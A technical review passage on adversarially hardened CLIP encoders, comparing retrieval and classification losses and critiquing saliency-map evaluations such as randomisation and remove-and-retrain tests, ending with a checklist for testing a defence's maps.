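The FARE encoders have higher recall than undefended CLIP here only because they are larger. The comparison has no undefended ViT-L/14, so it doesn't measure how much FARE reduced recall. However, a ViT-L/14 trained with FARE at 4/255 retrieves only about as well as an undefended ViT-B/16, which makes the larger model's extra computation hard to justify unless the user needs the robustness.

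Doubling the budget in FARE training lowered Recall@1 by 5.1 points on Flickr30k and 4.4 points on MS-COCO. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the same increase lowered mean classification accuracy by a similar amount, 5.9 points.

JPEG compression at quality 94 left recall almost unchanged, but quality 89 lowered Recall@1 by 3.2 points on Flickr30k and 1.7 on MS-COCO. Recall on Flickr30k fell at quality 99 but rose slightly at 94, so differences of one or two points on that dataset may be noise. Lazzaro and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the compression could design an attack to withstand it. They did not test saliency maps, and compression might itself shift a saliency map by changing fine detail in the image.

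TeCoA may harm image search more than FARE does. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested searches that use an image as the query. CLIP encoders hardened without labels, as in FARE, kept much more of their performance on clean images than those hardened with labels, as in TeCoA, and some came close to the original CLIP. The test used no captions, so it measures how well the encoders preserve the similarity ranking of images to other images, but not to texts.

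### Hardening the text encoder as well

A before-and-after comparison of clean recall for CLIP itself comes from Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They combined a FARE image encoder, tuned on ImageNet at 2/255, with a text encoder that they had hardened against spelling changes. Their method for the text encoder is called LEAF. It trains on 80,000 captions and minimises

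max over S′ of ‖f(S′) − f_orig(S)‖²

where S is the original caption and S′ is a version with one character changed. This is FARE's idea applied to text. To find a harmful change quickly, LEAF replaces the character at each of 50 random positions with a space and picks the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the worst.

One changed letter can turn "bear" into "beer". Without a safeguard, the loss would train the encoder to give both words the same embedding. LEAF therefore rejects changes that create new English words. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed this rule, the ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.6% to 65.5%. As they strengthened the unrestricted attacks, the text embeddings of ten ImageNet classes moved closer together. This would harm retrieval too, because texts with closer embeddings get more similar scores for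 any image.

If the text embedding also moves by up to μ, the limit for two images becomes 2λ + μ‖v₁ − v₂‖. The extra term is small for similar images. The limit for two captions likewise becomes 2μ + λ‖t_a − t_b‖, so hardening the text encoder removes the advantage that captions had when only the image embeddings moved.

The next table compares each untouched model with the version in which both encoders are hardened. All figures are clean results in percent. Recall is for retrieving MS-COCO images from captions, and the last column is the mean accuracy on 13 classification datasets other than the standard ImageNet test. The two larger models come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

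| Model | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | ImageNet accuracy | Mean of 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.11 / 48.71 | 73.79 / 73.71 | 76.4 / 72.6 | 71.6 / 66.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 58.64 / 56.80 | 81.29 / 80.65 | 77.2 / 76.8 | 77.9 / 70.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.64 / 55.98 | 82.22 / 79.33 | 77.8 / 72.0 | 76.9 / 69.0 |

Hardening both encoders lowered the ViT-L/14's Recall@1 by only 0.4 points, which would be about four queries in the 1,000-query test that Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe. Recall@1 fell by 1.8 points for the ViT-H/14 and 4.7 for the ViT-g/14. The ViT-g/14 also lost the most on ImageNet, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues think may be because they trained its image encoder with smaller batches.

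Hardening helped with misspelled queries. An attack that changed two characters to make the query resemble an unrelated text lowered the Recall@1 of the original ViT-L/14 from 49.1% to 30.7%. The hardened version scored 40.2% under the same attack. The published recall results cover only attacks on the text, so they don't show how well the rankings withstand changes to the images.

This retrieval test seems easier than the usual one. Lazzaro and colleagues found a Recall@1 of 36.2% on MS-COCO for a ViT-L/14 with FARE at 2/255, using 5,000 images, while the model with both encoders hardened reached 48.7% in this test. The most likely reason is that this test had fewer candidate images. With fewer images similar to the right one, the same shift in the embeddings would push it out of first place less often, so the loss of 0.4 points may understate the loss in a large collection.

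### Retrieval losses compared with classification losses

For all three models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested, Recall@1 fell by less than mean classification accuracy did, although by the ranking argument retrieval could have suffered more than classification.

Part of the difference comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which accuracy fell by 35 to 38 points. Without EuroSAT, the mean classification losses are about 2.9, 4.4 and 5.5 points for the three models, against retrieval losses of 0.4, 1.8 and 4.7. The ViT-H/14 lost more in retrieval than on ImageNet (1.8 points against 0.4), while the other two models lost less.

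The choice of images probably matters more here than the choice of task. MS-COCO consists of everyday photographs, which are much closer than satellite images to the ImageNet pictures used to tune the image encoders. Recall could fall far more in a search through satellite images or medical scans, just as classification accuracy does on EuroSAT.

Comparing the two search directions doesn't clearly support the argument either. If the argument is right, losses should be larger when searching for images by caption than when searching for captions by image. In Tian and colleagues' results for FARE and TeCoA, the loss was larger in one direction for ALBEF and in the other for TCL and BLIP, so neither direction was consistently worse, even if the direction labels are swapped. This is a weak test, because these models also use a fusion encoder to compare images with texts, and the limits apply only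 to a cosine between separate embeddings.

In all three of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' comparisons, Recall@5 fell by less than Recall@1, which does fit the idea that images with similar scores are changing places. For the ViT-g/14, Recall@5 fell by 2.9 points and Recall@1 by 4.7, so in many of the searches where the right image lost first place, it probably stayed in the top five. A person looking through a page of results might hardly notice this, but a system that automatically uses the first image would be wrong more often.

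## Maps that are stable but do not show what the model uses

An explainer that ignored the model and marked the centre of every picture would produce maps that are perfectly stable under any attack but explain nothing about the model's output. Using it would not reduce the model's accuracy or recall, and it might localise objects well, because people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle.

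Some real explainers come close to producing stable maps that do not show what the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared popular saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using any model. Several of the maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output.

### Testing whether a map depends on the model

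The parameter-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps before and after. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights do. A map that always highlights the centre of the image fails the test because it stays the same.

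The test has two versions. The cascading version starts at the output layer and randomises the layers one after another until none remain trained. The independent version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed on several image classifiers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random.

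A related test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. For CLIP, the equivalent would be training on mismatched captions, which would take a great deal of compute, whereas randomising the weights requires no training.

For a defended CLIP, the parameter-randomisation test would complement a stability score. The maps should stay similar when the image changes slightly and become dissimilar when the weights are randomised. If they stay similar in both cases, the stability comes from the explainer or the network's structure, and the maps show little about what the model learned.

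The result of a randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM's maps had about the same structural similarity after the weights were randomised as those of Guided Backprop, which failed the test. Gong and colleagues used structural similarity to show that Grad-CAM maps resist noise after tuning, so their scores of nearly 100% don't rule out maps that would look much the same with random weights. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, and only a rank correlation that kept the signs of the values fell to zero.

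A map can pass the weight-randomisation test without being faithful to the model. A program that scrambled the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may also make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map could be noise. This matters for defences that smooth the model, because randomisation would destroy the smoothness as well.

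The result of the randomisation test can also depend on the data and the similarity measure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a vision transformer and found that maps before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

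### What adversarial fine-tuning changes in CLIP's first layers

Part of a hardened CLIP behaves a little like the centre map. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions tuned by FARE and TeCoA at 4/255 and found that the most important differences were close to the input.

The first comparison used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. The first block of the tuned encoders didn't closely match any layer of ordinary CLIP. But the first block of ordinary CLIP resembled the third to sixth blocks of the tuned encoders, so the tuned encoders seem to process edges and textures a few blocks later.

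Next, they replaced the parts of ordinary CLIP with FARE's, one after another from the input onwards, and attacked each hybrid at 4/255. Replacing the embedding layer alone raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the later layers added little.

The embedding layer multiplies each patch of pixels by a set of learned filters. A Fourier transform of these filters showed that FARE's respond more strongly than CLIP's to low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and less strongly to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. FARE's layer therefore acts as a low-pass filter and weakens the fine-grained noise that many attacks add.

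The class token's attention in the first block also changed. In ordinary CLIP it follows outlines and textures, but in FARE it concentrates on white regions, often blank background. Nie and colleagues compared the block's attention output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. For pairs of unrelated photographs, it was 0.985 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. The attention output of FARE's first block is therefore almost the same whatever the picture shows. The proposed reason is that a small perturbation makes relatively little difference to pixels already close to the maximum value of 255.

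### R-Adapt and its accuracy

R-Adapt copies these two changes into an ordinary CLIP whose weights stay frozen. It first blurs the image with a Gaussian filter that multiplies the component at each frequency D by exp(−D²/2D₀²), usually with D₀ = 40. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats 40 times across the image keeps 61% of its strength, and the finest pattern, which repeats 112 times, keeps 2%.

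The method then changes the output h of the first block's attention to

ĥ = αA + βh

where A, the "anchor", is the same for every image. One version needs no training and takes A from ordinary CLIP's response to a white image. Another takes it from a hardened encoder such as FARE. A third, R-Adapt+, trains A on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images and changes nothing else.

The table gives mean accuracy over 16 datasets, in percent. The attack is the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack at 4/255.

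| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.3 | 50.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 |

R-Adapt+ lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy on average, against 13.6 for FARE, although it lost about 9 on both Food101 and EuroSAT. It also did better than FARE at retrieving Flickr30k captions from images, with a clean Recall@1 of 83.6% against 78.3%, compared with 86.0% for CLIP. These results support another finding from the replacement experiment, that clean accuracy on Flowers, a dataset outside the tuning data, fell as more of FARE's deeper layers were inserted. Changes to layers that add little robustness may therefore cause much of the loss in clean performance from adversarial fine-tuning.

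The robust accuracies look too high. FARE loses only 3.4 points under attack here, whereas Gong and colleagues found that its mean accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 61.2% to 32.4% at the same budget. R-Adapt's blur alone raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 0% to 57.5%, although an attacker who knows about a fixed blur can compute gradients through it. One would expect these results if the perturbations had been designed for ordinary CLIP and then reused on the defended encoders, but the published settings don't include which encoder the attack targeted.

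If the perturbations were reused, the conclusion about shallow layers would weaken too. A perturbation designed for CLIP's own embedding layer might fail once that layer was replaced, even if the deeper layers mattered against an attack designed for the modified model. The measurements of the filters and of the first block's attention output involve no attack, so this doubt doesn't affect them.

Nie and colleagues did not test saliency maps, but their method, R-Adapt, shows how one could mislead. When R-Adapt takes its anchor from FARE, β is 0, and the model discards the attention output it computes in the first block. A map of that block's attention weights would therefore describe a calculation that has no effect on the label.

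### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain tests provide the best evidence that hardened encoders rely on the regions their maps mark. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of test, which trains new networks on images with each map's highest-ranked pixels removed. A map scores better if accuracy falls more steeply.

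The ordinary deletion test uses altered images that look unlike anything the model has seen, and retraining the model on such images addresses this weakness. Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet images. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the classifier rather than from lost information.

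On this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages several maps, did worse than a single map, so a steadier map can also be less informative.

Gong and colleagues' tuned CLIP produced saliency maps that scored better than the original CLIP's, and better than FARE's on Imagenette and the bird photographs of CUB-200. They interpret this as evidence that tuning makes CLIP focus on important features.

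But the test measures the new networks, not CLIP. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that it therefore mostly indicates how well an explainer finds the key features of a dataset. If CLIP recognised a bird by the branch it sat on, a map marking the bird could still score well, because the new networks would need the bird. Redundant features can cause the opposite error. If either the beak or the wing is enough to identify a species, removing only the beak may not lower the new networks' accuracy, so a map marking the beak could score badly even if CLIP relied on it.

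The test also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each CUB-200 photograph at random. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Lower accuracy counts as a better score, so the rectangle did better even though neither choice involved a model. A map that always marked the centre would also remove a solid block, and might score even better if the birds are usually near the middle.

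They then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant meant to reduce the test's biases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect for one explainer, whose score rose to Grad-CAM's level after smoothing.

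A small example from Song and colleagues shows that a map can get the best possible score without containing any information about the model. An image has two random black-or-white pixels, and its label is the colour of the left one. A faithful map might mark either pixel, depending on the model. If it marks the right one, removing that pixel leaves the label easy to read. If a rule always marks the left pixel, removing the marked pixel always destroys the label, so the rule gets the best possible score.

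This bias could explain part of the improvement in simple gradient maps, which looked like scattered noise before tuning and formed connected shapes afterwards. It explains the Grad-CAM results less convincingly, because Grad-CAM maps are already coarse before tuning, and Song and colleagues found that blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM's score. Repeating the comparison after blurring both sets of CLIP maps equally would show how much of the gain remains.

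### Whether the findings conflict

Tuning moves CLIP's attention to blank white backgrounds in the first block, while its saliency maps move onto the object. Both can be true because the two observations concern different layers. The attention maps that Gong and colleagues illustrate come from the last block, and simple gradients cover the whole path from the pixels to the match score.

Strong attention to a white background also doesn't mean that the model uses the background to choose a label. The first block's attention output is nearly identical for all images, so it can do little to distinguish a dog from a car. Information about the object can bypass the attention step because a transformer adds each block's output to its input. Later blocks can then process the edges and textures, as the CKA results suggest they do.

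The change in the embedding layer may itself make gradient maps look cleaner. If a patch of pixels x becomes the embedding e = Wx, then the gradient of the score S with respect to the pixels is

∂S/∂x = Wᵀ · ∂S/∂e

so the pattern within each patch is a weighted sum of the filters in W. Smoother filters give a smoother pattern, whichever objects the deeper layers use. By the argument about blur, this could improve a remove-and-retrain score without any change in what CLIP relies on. It can't easily explain why the highest values moved onto the right object, since that depends on differences between patches.

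An experiment could separate these effects by putting a hardened encoder's early layers into ordinary CLIP, as Nie and colleagues did, and computing saliency maps at each stage. If replacing the embedding layer alone made the maps clean, most of the improvement would be in how the maps look rather than in how well they show what the model uses.

### Stability for one explainer and not another

Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that a high learning rate can make a vision transformer classifier's gradient maps more stable and its Rollout maps less stable. CLIP could have the same problem, because a loss that keeps the embedding unchanged can still let the attention weights change. Suppose two patches both have the value 0.5. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the class token receives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If an attack swaps the weights, the token still receives 0.5. The embedding is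 unchanged, so FARE's loss is zero, but the raw attention map has reversed.

Rollout could have the opposite problem and look more stable than it should. The usual version gives equal weight to each layer's attention and to the skip connection around it. If every patch in the first block had the same attention pattern, that pattern would make up half of the final map, whatever the later layers did. In a FARE encoder, half of the map could then mark white background and barely change with the attack or the object. Nie and colleagues examined the class token's attention, so it isn't known whether all patches share the same pattern.

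Gong and colleagues say the benefits of their tuning do not depend on the explainer. For Rollout and M2IB, they support this only with example pictures, in which the maps look sparser and closer to the object after tuning. They measured stability only for Grad-CAM, so they have not tested whether it carries over to other explainers.

### Reliance that the map no longer shows

A penalty on the map could also teach a model to hide its use of the background. Suppose that a model scores photographs of cows with

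S = 0.2 · o + 0.8 · g(b)

where o and b run from 0 to 1 and measure how clearly the cow and the grass appear. The function g rises from 0 to 1 as b goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and is flat everywhere else. In a photograph with o = b = 0.9, the gradient is 0.2 for the cow and 0 for the grass. The map marks only the cow, and small changes to the picture don't move it. Yet covering the cow lowers the score by 0.18, and covering the grass lowers it by 0.8.

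A gradient penalty can push a model towards this result, because flattening the model's response to grass around the training photographs reduces the penalty without removing the reliance on grass. Integrated gradients computed from a blank image would reveal that reliance, since they include the steep part of g and assign 0.8 to the grass. A deletion test would also reveal it.

Even if a penalty on patch-text maps, such as TGA-ZSR's, made every map mark the object, the class token that decides the label could still use information from the background. The experiments on map penalties described earlier don't test whether this happens.

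The closest evidence comes from a study of faces that did not use a map penalty. Agarwal covered the faces in 200 photographs of people at work with black patches, then counted how often the most important pixels lay inside the patch. For zero-shot CLIP, this happened in 12.50% of the photographs of women and 21.17% of those of men. With an added classification layer, the shares rose to 20.45% and 29.41%. Agarwal suggests that the layer had learned to use the location of the face as a stand-in for gender. The black patch may also attract attention simply because it is unusual. The map was useful here because it revealed a suspicious cue. A penalty that kept importance away from faces could hide that cue from the map while the model continued to use it.

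### Counting correct labels and correct maps together

Average accuracy and average localisation don't show how often a model gets both the label and the map right on the same image. If a model labels 70% of images correctly and its maps hit the object in 74%, the share of images with both correct could be anywhere from 44% to 70%.

In the user study by Gong and colleagues, when the tuned CLIP chose the wrong class, people could often find the right one from its maps. But those maps didn't explain the model's answer, because the tester had supplied the true class name. Localisation scores that use the true class for every image have the same limitation. Agarwal avoided part of the problem by comparing maps only on images that both versions of CLIP had labelled correctly.

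A joint score would use the map for the class the model chose, and count an image as a success only if the label is right and the map highlights the evidence for that label. Reporting the four combinations of right or wrong label and right or wrong map separately would be more informative, because the joint score does not distinguish a correct label with a map on the background from a wrong label with a map on the object.

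### Tests to run before trusting a defence's maps

A defence should pass all of the following tests on the same encoder, with the undefended version as a baseline.

1. **An attack on the map.** The attacker should know about the defence and search for the change that moves the map most while keeping the label. The test should include a gradient explainer and an attention explainer, at least one of which played no part in training.
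2. **Random weights.** The maps should lose their resemblance to the originals, measured by a rank correlation that keeps the signs. A centre map and an edge detector make useful controls.
3. **Deletion on the defended model.** Removing the marked pixels should lower its score faster than removing a random block of the same size. Testers should repeat this with several replacement colours, and blur the maps of both encoders equally before any remove-and-retrain comparison.
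4. **A change of background.** Testers should paste the same objects onto new backgrounds. If the maps put 10% of their value on the background but 40% of the labels change, the maps are hiding something.
5. **Labels and maps together.** The share of images with both a correct label and a correct map should not fall.
6. **Clean accuracy and Recall@K.** The test sets should include kinds of image that the defence's training data lacked, such as satellite pictures.
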